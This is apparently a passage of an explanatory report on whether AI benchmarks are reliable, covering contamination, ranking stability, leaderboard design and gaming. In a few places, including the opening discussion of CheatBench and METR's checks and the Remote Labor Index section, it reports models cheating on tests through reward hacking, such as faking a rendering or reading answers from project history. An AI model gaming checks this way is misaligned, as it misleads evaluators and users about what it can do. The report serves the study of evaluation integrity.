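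Anthropic's results on CheatBench suggest that developers have considerable control over how much their models cheat. In the nine categories other than sycophancy, the average cheating rate was 49% for Claude Opus 5 and 11% for its successor, Opus 5.5. The drop could partly reflect the newer model's better recognition of tests, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that cheating must grow with each generation. Developers also choose the rewards used in training and can undo a training run that goes wrong, as Anthropic did.

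The people who build the tests bear some of the responsibility. If they leave the answer in the project's history and don't forbid looking there, a model that reads it may be doing what a sensible programmer would do. But a developer that runs the benchmarks for its own announcement can inspect the runs before it publishes a score. If it finds shortcuts, counting those runs as successes without saying so is its own decision, and makes the score misleading in the same way that leaked questions would.

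OpenAI accepts part of this in its guidance on third-party evaluations, which says that reports need to explain how evaluators checked for reward hacking. There is no obvious reason for companies to explain less when they publish scores in their own launch announcements. METR published all three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can see how much such an explanation can matter.

METR had signed a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed the post beforehand. METR says it understood the review to concern confidential information and that its conclusions did not change as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

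## Do benchmarks still tell better models from worse ones?

A benchmark can give inaccurate scores and still rank two models correctly, and for many purposes the ranking is enough. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks on this basis, but he also repeats the critics' main complaints in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), including gaming and the distorted picture that scores give of what models can do. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as a researcher who thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be repaired.

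Hardt is puzzled that benchmarks worked at all. A test set gives a fair estimate only if nobody uses it to choose between models, and machine learning researchers constantly used test sets that way. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things like frogs and trucks, and each paper involved further unpublished trials. Luck alone would not have inflated the scores much. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of 0.3 points, and the luckiest of 15,000 equally good models would score only about 1.2 points too high. The greater danger was that researchers kept building on the last winner, so small lucky choices could have added up over the years until models suited those 10,000 pictures and few others.

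Yet image recognition improved a great deal. Hardt argues that if progress in AI is real, benchmarks must in some sense have worked. Freiesleben and Zezulka point to the 2024 Nobel Prize that John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared for predicting protein structures, and call it the first for benchmark-driven research. Some results were also unwelcome to the field, which is a good sign in a test. Quanta Magazine recounts that in 1987 DARPA's first speech benchmark showed that the AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods, and funding dried up.

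AI has improved while researchers used benchmarks, but this does not prove that benchmarks caused the improvement, since computers also became faster and datasets larger. Hardt's more specific claim, that model rankings carry over to new data even when scores don't, is easier to test.

### New pictures for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original teams' steps as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and paid crowdworkers to check the labels under the original instructions. They then ran a decade's worth of existing models on the 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

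Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. But the order hardly changed, as four of the ImageNet models show:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
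| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model with 80% on the old test would get 68.6% on the new one, and a model with 70% would get 57.5%, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 11.1. It should have shrunk if later models had owed their lead to years of tuning on the old pictures. On CIFAR-10 the gap grew more, with each point of difference on the old test becoming 1.69 points on the new one.

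The more likely reason for the drop is that the new pictures were a little harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how readily crowdworkers had agreed that a picture belonged to its class. On the version with the most agreement, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. On the version that best matched the original, they scored 11.8 points lower. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how the test pictures are chosen.

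They also sketch why a harder test might leave the order alone. Give each model a single skill level s, and let the difficulty of the pictures follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ is a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Raising μ lowers every model's accuracy, but the model with the higher s always stays ahead. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. It depends on the assumption that one number describes a model's skill, which is reasonable for naming objects in photographs and much less so for a chatbot that also writes code and gives medical advice.

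Their study does not rule out one kind of overfitting, as they acknowledge. Years of reusing the benchmark might have raised every score by about the same amount without changing the models' ranking.

### ImageNot

The new test sets still resembled the old ones, and the models had learned from ImageNet's own training pictures. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each, but made it as different as possible otherwise. None of its classes appear in ImageNet. A program chose the pictures from a huge web crawl by matching captions to class names, with no human check, so many labels are wrong. The pictures in the two datasets differ so much that a classifier could tell which one a picture came from 97% of the time.

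Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine influential model designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), and trained each from scratch on the new data. They knew which ranking they hoped for, and could have kept adjusting a model until it reached the rank they wanted. To prevent this, they set the same tuning budget for every design in advance and widened the search only if a model failed to train.

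The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy was lower on ImageNot, at roughly 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85%, but the designs improved on AlexNet by almost the same ratio on both datasets (slope 1.01, correlation 0.99). Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that researchers could have made much the same discoveries with ImageNot as the benchmark.

Wrong labels did not spoil the order, because random mistakes in an answer key hurt all models in the same way. If a share α of the labels is intact and the rest are random, a model with true accuracy s and a chance level of p will score on average

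αs + (1 − α)p

Every lead shrinks by the factor α, but the ranking stays the same. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that Hardt's group proved it is best to collect a single label for each item when ranking models with unreliable annotators. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified are more harmful, because they favour models that remember the original fix.

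ImageNot is strong but limited evidence about the 2010s. Its nine designs spanned 28 points of accuracy, which makes their order easier to preserve than that of today's leading models, which are often a point or two apart. Salaudeen and Hardt note that earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues found rankings on some small, old image sets that matched ImageNet's less closely, though the correlation was still strong. Even ImageNet became less informative among the best models. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models against corrected labels and found that old and new scores were strongly related among the weaker half of the models, but less so among the best. Some of the best models already agreed with the corrected labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did.

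### Equal and unequal inflation

The same reasoning applies to gaming. Suppose three models would get 70%, 65% and 60% on a clean test:

| Model | Clean score | All inflated by 10 points | Inflated by 0, 4 and 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 65 | 75 | 69 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 72 |

Equal inflation doesn't change the ranking, but the unequal inflation in the last column puts the worst model first. C overtakes A only if its score rises by over 10 points more than A's, because A's real lead is 10 points. When models are closer in real ability, a smaller difference in inflation is enough to reverse their order.

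Differences in testing conditions are already big enough to obscure which model is better. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports tests by Epoch AI in which changing only the agent software moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Scores also depend on which company hosts the model. GLM-4.6 got about 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and under 40% through others, because of faults such as replies that broke off early. Hosts tended to run new models less reliably than established ones, so a comparison made just after a launch, when most people are looking, can understate the new model's ability.

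*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) describes how, in early September 2026, published coding scores alone suggested that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of GPT-6 and that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was far behind. Marie doubts this ranking and complains that developers had disclosed very little about the software, prompts and sampling behind their scores. Muse Spark may have been the best model, but readers could not tell from the scores whether the ranking was due to the models or the test conditions.

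### Why Hardt's defence is weaker for language models

Hardt himself doubts that the stability of the ImageNet era has lasted. In those years everyone trained on the same pictures, so a better result pointed to a better method. Outsiders cannot inspect what language models train on, and one developer may have gathered far more material that resembles the test. Hardt asks whether you would prefer a worse student who prepared more for the exam or a better student who prepared less. Anyone who wants the better student has to correct for preparation, which he recommends doing by giving every model the same fine-tuning.

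How much preparation for a test changes the rankings depends on the kind of preparation. Xiao and Cheng found that leaked questions barely changed the rankings they studied. This is close to what Recht and colleagues saw with pictures, and it supports Hardt's old defence. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that rankings changed considerably when some models had practised for the test more than others. New questions in the same format do not show whether a model has practised that format, so agreement between an old test and a new version of it is weaker evidence for language models than it was for ImageNet.

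Hardt's second reason concerns scores that combine many tasks, which were rare in the ImageNet era. He also worries that people are running out of ways to grade models that know more than they do. Another model can do the grading, but model judges favour their own output. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a small number of human-checked answers. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, though, Hardt reports that even the best possible correction reduces the number of human-checked answers needed by at most half.

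### How a weak model can reorder the leaders

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a benchmark with many tasks as an election. Each task is a voter that ranks the models, and the leaderboard combines those rankings into one. In the early 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can always do this while meeting a few modest conditions. One is that no single voter decides everything. Another is that if every voter prefers one candidate to another, that candidate finishes ahead. A third, which is the one that usually fails, is that the order of two candidates should depend only on how voters rank those two.

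Some leaderboards rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins across all opponents and tasks. HELM, a broad suite of language tests, is one of them. Take an invented case with five tasks. Model A beats model B on three and loses on two, so A leads by 60% to 40%. Then somebody adds a weak model, C:

| Tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A, B | A, B, C |
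| 4 and 5 | B, A | B, C, A |

Each model now has ten comparisons. A beats B three times and C three times, for a win rate of 60%. B beats A twice and C all five times, for 70%. C wins only 20%, but adding it puts B in first place, even though A's and B's answers are the same as before.

A defender could say that C was relevant because its results showed that A does very badly on tasks 4 and 5, worse than a weak model, which the first table did not show. This is a fair point about what win rates leave out. But the ranking then depends on which other models are on the list, and a developer could add weak models that raise its own model's rank.

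The reversal can happen only if the tasks rank the models differently. If all five had ranked them A, B, C, adding C would have changed nothing. This is the intuition behind Zhang and Hardt's main result, that the more a benchmark's tasks differ in how they rank models, the more easily trivial changes alter the overall order. At one extreme, a benchmark made of a hundred copies of one task is perfectly stable but measures nothing beyond that task.

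Rankings by average score have a similar weakness. Adding new models doesn't affect the order of the existing ones, but changing the spread of scores on a task can. Suppose model A scores 90% and 50% on two tasks, and model B scores 70% and 65%. A leads on average, 70 to 67.5. If half of the first task's answer key is replaced with random labels, and the chance level is 10%, the formula for noisy labels gives A 50% on that task and B 40%. A is still ahead on the first task and B on the second, but B now leads on average, 52.5 to 50.

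Zhang and Hardt measured both effects on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that count wins. For each, they used a program to search for the harmless-looking change that disturbed the ranking most. Among the averaging benchmarks, diversity and sensitivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.96. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks ranked models very differently, at least one of 100 models could move about 45 places even when no task lost more than half of its correct labels. For the win-rate benchmarks, they started with the top fifth of the models and added others from below. In more than half of those benchmarks, a leading model could move at least half the length of the list. The correlation with diversity was weaker, at 0.61, perhaps partly because they had to fill in missing scores.

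These are worst cases found by deliberate search, not estimates of how much a ranking shifts in ordinary use. Calling the changes irrelevant is also debatable for averages, because randomising half of a task's labels amounts to halving the task's weight, and nobody has shown that equal weights are correct. On that reading, a leaderboard with varied tasks mostly reflects its designer's choice of weights. The designer can try [other rules for combining scores](), but Arrow's theorem means no rule based on rankings will satisfy everyone.

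A combined ranking depends less on the choice and weighting of tests when the tests agree. Desai and colleagues found agreement between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, so an average over them should be fairly stable. A single safety ranking would depend much more on which tests it included and how much each counted. A buyer who cares about one task can avoid the problem by using that task's score instead of the total.

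### Results outside tests

Models have become better at work that people pay for, which suggests that benchmark gains are not all gaming. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety, tests agents on projects like those clients post on freelance sites such as Upwork. According to IT Brew, the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of them in 2025. Mantas Mazeika, one of the centre's researchers, described the rest as garbage. By October 2026 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic did passable work on about a fifth of the same tasks.

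The eightfold rise on the index of freelance projects is hard to explain if models' ability has stood still, which is evidence against the view that recent benchmark progress is an illusion. But the rise cannot show how much of any particular score reflects ability. Frontier models gained 57 points on SWE-bench Pro in eight months, and the index could have risen just as fast whether ability accounted for 50 of those points or only 30. The gap between about 20% on the index and 80% on SWE-bench Pro doesn't measure gaming either, because the freelance projects are different work and may be harder.

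The index is also a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks, so it is open to the same pressures. Mazeika says his team first noticed reward hacking there, such as when an agent used an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. Any fake that the graders missed would count as a success. The index would be more useful for judging rankings if someone compared its order of models with the order on popular coding and reasoning tests. A model that ranked high on those tests and low on the index would deserve a closer look, though it might just be bad at design work.

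A second comparison looks at what programmers produce with AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of software by only 30%. Someone who distrusts benchmarks might conclude that most of the apparent gain is worthless. A simple calculation shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that writing code takes up 35% of the work behind a release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The time per release falls to

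0.65 + 0.35 / 2.8 = 0.775

of what it was, so a team can make about 29% more releases. All the extra code in this example is as good as the old code. The bottleneck has moved to the other work, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the results.

The 35% figure is invented, and poor code could produce the same pattern. METR found that many patches that pass tests are not good enough to merge, and a team that has to repair them also releases less than its activity suggests. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to look at teams that speed up their reviews. They should start to release more if bottlenecks are to blame, but will mostly let more faults through if the code is bad.

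Neither explanation shows whether benchmarks rank models correctly, because the 180% and 30% figures describe the effect of AI tools in general, not the difference between models. A company could find out for its own work by randomly assigning similar jobs to two models and counting how many results it keeps from each. With 100 jobs per model and about half of the results good enough to keep, the standard error of the difference would be 7 percentage points. A test of that size could detect a large difference between models, but not the narrow leads that decide first place on a leaderboard.

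## Which changes to test design make gaming harder?

Few buyers can try two models on a hundred jobs each, so most will keep relying on published benchmarks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI companies learn where to spend their training budgets. Scores rose more than the benefit to customers when two conditions both held. The benchmark weighted its subjects differently than customers would have, and companies had learned that working on the benchmark raised scores faster than working on customers' needs. This result depends on the simulation's rules and can't show how large the gap is in the real market. Designers can address the first condition by bringing the test closer to real use, and the second by making test-specific work less effective at raising scores. Most of the remedies that researchers propose address the second.

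### Secret questions

The organisers of a held-out test keep its questions secret and publish only each model's score. But if a company runs its model on its own servers, the organisers have to send the company every question. Wohnig and colleagues warn that these questions may end up in the training data of the company's next model. The company doesn't receive the answer key, but its staff or a stronger model could work out many of the answers.

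The organisers can reduce this risk by using each question only once, or by running the model themselves on an offline machine. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that companies submit their models in sealed software packages, which would also protect the models from copying. A company would still have to trust the package to keep its model, its most valuable property, secure.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, as FrontierMath's history suggests. Outsiders can't tell whether secret questions favour one company, and the organisers alone decide what counts as a correct answer. Wohnig and colleagues propose delayed publication as a compromise. Before a test begins, its organisers publish a hash, a short code computed from the file of questions that would change if even one character in the file did. After retiring the questions, the organisers publish them with the models' replies, and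 anyone can recompute the hash to check that nobody altered the test after seeing the results.

A matching hash does not show that the questions were fair or the answers right. The public also can't start checking them until companies have advertised their scores. Even so, if Epoch AI had been free to retire and publish fifty FrontierMath problems every few months, outside mathematicians might have found the errors much earlier.

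### New questions

Benchmarks need new questions even if nobody leaks the old ones, because a test can't separate models well once several of them score close to the maximum. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) examined reported results on 52 benchmarks and found that at least one model family had reached 80% on 27 of them, including nearly all of those released before 2025. Contamination may explain some of these high scores, and real progress may explain others.

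Some benchmarks already replace their questions regularly. LiveBench, run by a single research team, does so every month, and Wohnig and colleagues regard it as proof that regular updates slow leakage. The best evidence that new questions matter is still that some models did worse on GSM1k than on the test it was modeled on.

The main cost of replacing a test's questions is writing new ones. For a test as hard as FrontierMath, each replacement would take a large part of the original budget. Organisers could save money by writing fewer questions, but the scores would be less precise. For a model that gets 80% on 100 questions, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which is larger than most of the leads companies advertise.

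Replacing questions also makes it harder to compare models tested at different times. Wohnig and colleagues argue that it is fairest to write the questions before the models come out, give them to every model at the same time and never use them again. Writers who already know a model can choose questions that favor or disadvantage it. But a company that finishes its model the day after a round would have to wait for the next one, and a score of 82% in spring might not mean the same as 82% in autumn.

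PeerBench, the prototype by Wohnig and colleagues, mostly gives up this ideal so that new models can get a score immediately. It keeps a pool of live questions, tests each model once on each question, and gradually retires and publishes the old ones. A new model's first score may be too high if the company's earlier models were already tested on the pool. The model's score becomes fair only after the platform has replaced all of those questions. The proposal includes working software, but Wohnig and colleagues have not measured whether it reduces gaming.

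New questions in an old format do little to counter training on the test task. To counter it, the organisers would have to change the format or give every model the same fine-tuning.

### Questions written to defeat the models

A more ambitious way to renew a benchmark is to add questions that current models get wrong. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced a website where people tried, over several rounds, to write examples that fooled the best current models. Developers were meant to train on the examples that succeeded, and people would then look for weaknesses in the next model, so the benchmark would get harder as models improved.

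Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved that this process can stall after three rounds. They assume that developers can always build a model whose error rate on the current data is at most ε, and that people can then find every case it gets wrong. In each round, developers train a new model on a mixture of the original data and every batch of mistakes found so far, in equal parts. A majority vote among all the models decides the final answer to each question.

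Three rounds reduce the error from about ε to a constant times ε², so from 10% to something on the order of 1%. The vote among the three models is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong on the same question, and training on earlier mistakes makes this rare. But Shirali and colleagues constructed cases in which the error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds follow.

Later models can forget what earlier ones learned. After nine batches of mistakes, the mixture has ten equal parts. A model allowed a 10% error rate on the mixture can get one whole batch wrong, repeating every mistake that batch was meant to correct.

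A worst case might never occur in practice, so Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process on CIFAR-10 and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. They kept only examples that one of their models had already classified correctly, so an error rate of zero was possible. The vote's error rate did not reach zero in either simulation. On CIFAR-10, runs that began well or badly stayed that way, which suggests that more rounds would not have helped.

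Wrong labels make the problem worse, because a good model "fails" on mislabelled examples, which people then add to the test. If 2% of the labels are wrong and a model is right on 98% of the rest, about half of its apparent mistakes will be errors in the answer key, so about half of the new "hard" examples will be faulty. A more elaborate design, which runs three rounds inside each of three larger rounds, reduces the error to the order of ε³. It takes nine rounds of data collection, and Shirali and colleagues doubt that organisers could manage anything much more deeply nested.

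The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems correctly summarises the result as showing that progress in dynamic benchmarks can stall after a few iterations. The theorem is about whether models keep improving when they are trained on questions chosen because a model failed them. It is not an argument against replacing leaked questions with ordinary new ones.

Choosing questions this way can also make a comparison unfair. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam because its organisers kept only questions that five particular models had failed. Suppose two models each solve half of a large set of questions, and their successes are unrelated. If the organisers keep only the questions that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second scores about 50%, although they are equally good.

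### The Ladder

A developer can tune a model to a secret test without seeing any of the questions, as long as it can submit many versions and see every score. Some of the changes that raise the score are real improvements and others just happen to suit those questions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that gives away less information. They state the method in terms of errors, where lower is better. In terms of scores, it works like this:

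1. Choose a step η, such as one percentage point, and set the best score to zero.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden test.
3. If the score is more than η above the best score, round it to the nearest multiple of η, publish it and make it the new best score.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Here is a team's run of six submissions with a step of one point:

| Submission | Score on the hidden test | Score it had to exceed | Published score |
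|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | 1 | 70 |
| 2 | 70.9 | 71 | 70 |
| 3 | 71.2 | 71 | 71 |
| 4 | 71.6 | 72 | 71 |
| 5 | 70.8 | 72 | 71 |
| 6 | 72.4 | 72 | 72 |

The fourth submission did a little better than the third and the fifth did a little worse, but the team sees 71 both times. An ordinary leaderboard would have shown the difference, and the team might have kept a change that helped only by luck. Since the published score rises by at least one point each time it changes, it can rise only about a hundred times, no matter how many submissions the team makes.

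To show how much an ordinary leaderboard reveals about the hidden answers, Blum and Hardt describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question with the majority answer among them. The majority vote combines the small advantage that each of these lists has over chance. With 1,000 random lists and 4,000 questions, the combined list would score about 61%, but still only 50% on any other questions.

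Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 hidden labels. The scoring method used by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, soon gave scores that were much too good, while the Ladder's were only slightly off. In theory, an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, but the Ladder's grows at most with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can therefore multiply an ordinary leaderboard's error by ten, while raising the limit on the Ladder's error by only about a quarter.

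They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had, and the few swaps among the top ten were not statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows only that the Ladder does little damage to an honest contest. It can't show whether the Ladder would improve a dishonest one, or how the teams would have behaved with less feedback.

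The main drawback is that developers who make small but real improvements can't see them. A fixed step may also be too large late in a contest, when gains get smaller. Blum and Hardt therefore give a version that uses the data to set the step, at one standard error of the difference in score between the new submission and the best one so far. If the two submissions get different results on 50 questions of a 500-question test, the new one has to gain more than about 1.4 percentage points, or seven questions.

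A team can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If the test stays the same size, eight accounts double the limit on the error. An AI company might get the same advantage by submitting through subsidiaries or partners.

The Ladder also depends on hidden answers. Developers can score themselves on a public benchmark such as MMLU as often as they like, and no leaderboard rule can stop them. The Ladder's guarantee doesn't cover Chatbot Arena either, because the Arena has no fixed test set. But the Arena could limit feedback in the same way. If the company that tested 27 private variants had learned only whether each one clearly beat the last, it would have found it harder to pick the luckiest.

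Blum and Hardt's analysis may also help explain why thousands of papers could reuse CIFAR-10 with so little harm to the rankings. If researchers use a test set only to check whether a new model is well ahead of the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

### The rule for combining scores

A developer that trains on leaked questions may not need all of them to reach first place on a benchmark with many tasks. The number depends on how the leaderboard combines the results. Gordienko and colleagues study this by treating the benchmark as an election in which each task is a voter that ranks the models. Training on a task is like bribing that voter to rank the developer's model first.

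A plain average is easy to rig because improving one very bad score can raise it a lot. In an invented benchmark with ten tasks and five models, the leader scores 75% on every task. Your model scores 70% on eight tasks, where it comes third, and 20% on the other two, where it comes last, so its average is 60%. If you train it on the answers to those two tasks and it scores 100% on both, its average rises to 76%, which puts it in first place.

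Under mean win rate, the leaderboard counts only how many rivals a model beats on each task. Raising your model's score from 20% to 100% now adds four wins per task, and raising it from 70% to 75.1% on another task would have added two. The leader starts with 40 wins out of 40 and your model with 16. To overtake the leader, you would have to train on seven of the ten tasks, which would give your model 34 wins to the leader's 33.

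Gordienko and colleagues did this calculation not only for MMLU but also for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and compared four rules. They assumed that training on one task changes nothing on the others. The table gives the number of tasks that the median model needs:

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16 | 13 |
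| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Pairwise majority puts one model ahead of another if it does at least as well on half or more of the tasks.

A model already near the top needs fewer tasks to reach first place under any rule. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could have reached first place with five subjects or fewer under the plain average, and one under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the corresponding shares were about 1% and 0.5%. Mean win rate makes gaming much harder for an average model, but helps less against a strong contender.

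With mean win rate, adding a weak model can still change the order of the leaders. Partly for this reason, HELM switched from mean win rate to average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025. With pairwise majority, adding a model doesn't change which of two others is ahead, but the results can form a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. There was no such cycle at the top of either leaderboard.

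### Why computational difficulty offers little protection

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard when a leaderboard ranks models by mean win rate. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly as the number of tasks grows, and most computer scientists think none exists. This does not rule out a developer working out how to rig a particular leaderboard, since some cases may still be easy to solve.

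But NP-hardness is about how hard the worst cases become as a problem grows, and real benchmarks are small. With 24 tasks there are about 17 million possible sets, and a computer can try them all. MMLU has far too many sets for that, but standard optimisation software still found the exact answer for each of its models. Gordienko and colleagues used these methods to get the numbers in the table.

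A developer also doesn't need to find the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on. If all tasks take equal effort, a fast method can find a set with at most one and a half times the minimum number of tasks, plus one. If ten tasks would be enough, it finds at most 16. A developer willing to train on every leaked task doesn't need to choose a set at all. A benchmark's protection therefore comes from the number of tasks a cheat needs, because training on more of them takes more effort and is easier to detect.

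### How developers respond to the rules

Any change to a test also changes what developers do next. In *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026), Yatong Chen, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond. According to Gordienko and colleagues' summary, the test designer sets the rules, and competing developers then decide how much to invest in work that raises only the benchmark score. Chen, Zhang and Hardt ask whether the game reaches a stable outcome and whether the resulting ranking reflects the models' underlying ability.

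A much simpler game shows why the designer's move matters. Suppose each extra point is worth 16 to a developer, and that gaining g points by test-specific work costs kg²/2. The developer stops when the next point would cost as much as it brings in, at g = 16/k. Model A deserves 80% and its developer has k = 4. Model B deserves 77%, but its developer is better at gaming and has k = 2. The designer can choose between these rules:

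| Rules | A's published score | B's published score |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 84 | 85 |
| Gaming costs twice as much for both | 82 | 81 |
| Gaming costs twice as much for A only | 82 | 85 |

Making gaming twice as hard for both developers leaves the two scores inflated but restores the right order. In the last row, gaming becomes harder only for A's developer, so the order stays wrong and B's lead grows from one point to three. A secret test could have this effect if only one company had access to the questions.

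In this example, the amount of gaming stabilizes because each point has the same value. It may not stabilize if only first place earns a prize. B's developer games just enough to pass A, and A's developer responds, until one of them gives up because competing costs more than the prize is worth. The winner can then save money by gaming less, which gives the loser a reason to start again.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analyses a related game in which developers invest in real abilities, such as coding and mathematics, to win more comparisons. This game does have a stable outcome if the returns on further investment in an ability diminish fast enough. Developers with similar strengths then tend to build similar models, but a developer that is much better at one ability may specialise in it.

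Data from the Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, fit the second possibility fairly well. Developers improved most in the categories where they were behind, yet kept some of their strengths. Raman and colleagues also found that the leading models were getting closer together overall. If that is right, publishing a score for each category gives buyers more to choose by than publishing a single rank.

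### Allowing for the difficulty of each question

A test with changing questions needs a way to compare a model that took an easy version with one that took a hard version. School examiners have long dealt with this through item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each person who answers it. A common version is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

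where θ is the ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The formula has the same shape as the Arena's, with a question in place of the rival model.

Suppose a = 1 for all questions. A model with ability 1 gets 73% on a test where every question has difficulty 0, while a more able model, with ability 1.5, gets 62% on a test where every question has difficulty 1. To put the two tests on one scale, the organisers need some questions that appear in both or some models that took both, but reused questions have more time to leak.

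The method can also help find faulty or leaked questions. If strong models get a question wrong more often than weak ones do, a is negative and the answer key may be wrong. Truong and Koyejo looked for such patterns when they searched benchmarks for faulty questions. A leak may produce a different pattern. A model with ability 0 should get about 5% of the questions with difficulty 3, so if it gets eight out of ten right and misses several easy ones, somebody should check its training data, though the model may just have had special training in the subject of the hard questions. Jacob and Levitt used similar reasoning to find cheating in Chicago classrooms.

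The estimates require results on every question from many models. If all of those models have seen a question, it looks easy rather than leaked. Models from one company also tend to make similar mistakes, so fifty models may provide much less information than fifty unrelated people would. The formula assumes a single ability, which seems acceptable for knowledge and reasoning questions, which ranked models similarly in the study by Desai and colleagues, but not for a mixture of safety tests.

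A designer should check a new test's convergent and discriminant validity by comparing it with existing tests. Comparing it with tests of the same ability can expose gaming as well as bad design. If most models score about the same on four similar mathematics tests, but one model gets 88% on the most famous test and 74% on the others, that model's developer has probably prepared for the famous one. The developer could avoid this gap by preparing for all four, but that would cost more and might make the model better at mathematics.

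### Documentation and audit trails

Some forms of gaming work only because readers don't know how a developer got its score. Two reviews list what benchmark designers should document. *BetterBench* (2024), by Anka Reuel and colleagues, rated 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices. Quality varied widely, and most of the benchmarks did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to reproduce. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks recommends that designers define what they want to measure, test that and as little else as possible, prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, study the errors models make, and explain why the score supports the claim.

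Following such a list mostly improves the test. It does less to stop a developer from gaming a good test, and a designer can fill in a checklist without doing the work it calls for. But a clear definition of what a test measures makes it easier to object when a company presents a programming test as a test of "reasoning".

Developers also need to keep records of the exact model version, the prompts, the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and every reply. A reader could then see whether a company had counted the best of five attempts, or had tried ten prompt formats on its own model and only one on a rival's. The records would also show many of the shortcuts that agents take, as METR's checks on GPT-5.6 Sol did. However, publishing every reply would expose the questions, so organisers can release a secret test's full records only after they retire it.

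Wohnig and colleagues want to treat AI tests like supervised exams. Every model would run in the same sealed environment, which would log all inputs and outputs and sign them with hashes so that nobody could alter them unnoticed. Old questions would remain available for practice, and new secret ones would decide the official score. Developers could no longer choose test conditions that favor their models or quietly drop a bad run.

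Testing models under identical conditions is not always fair, though, as the argument over GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. An exam could report results with and without a company's own software, but someone would have to decide which software to allow.

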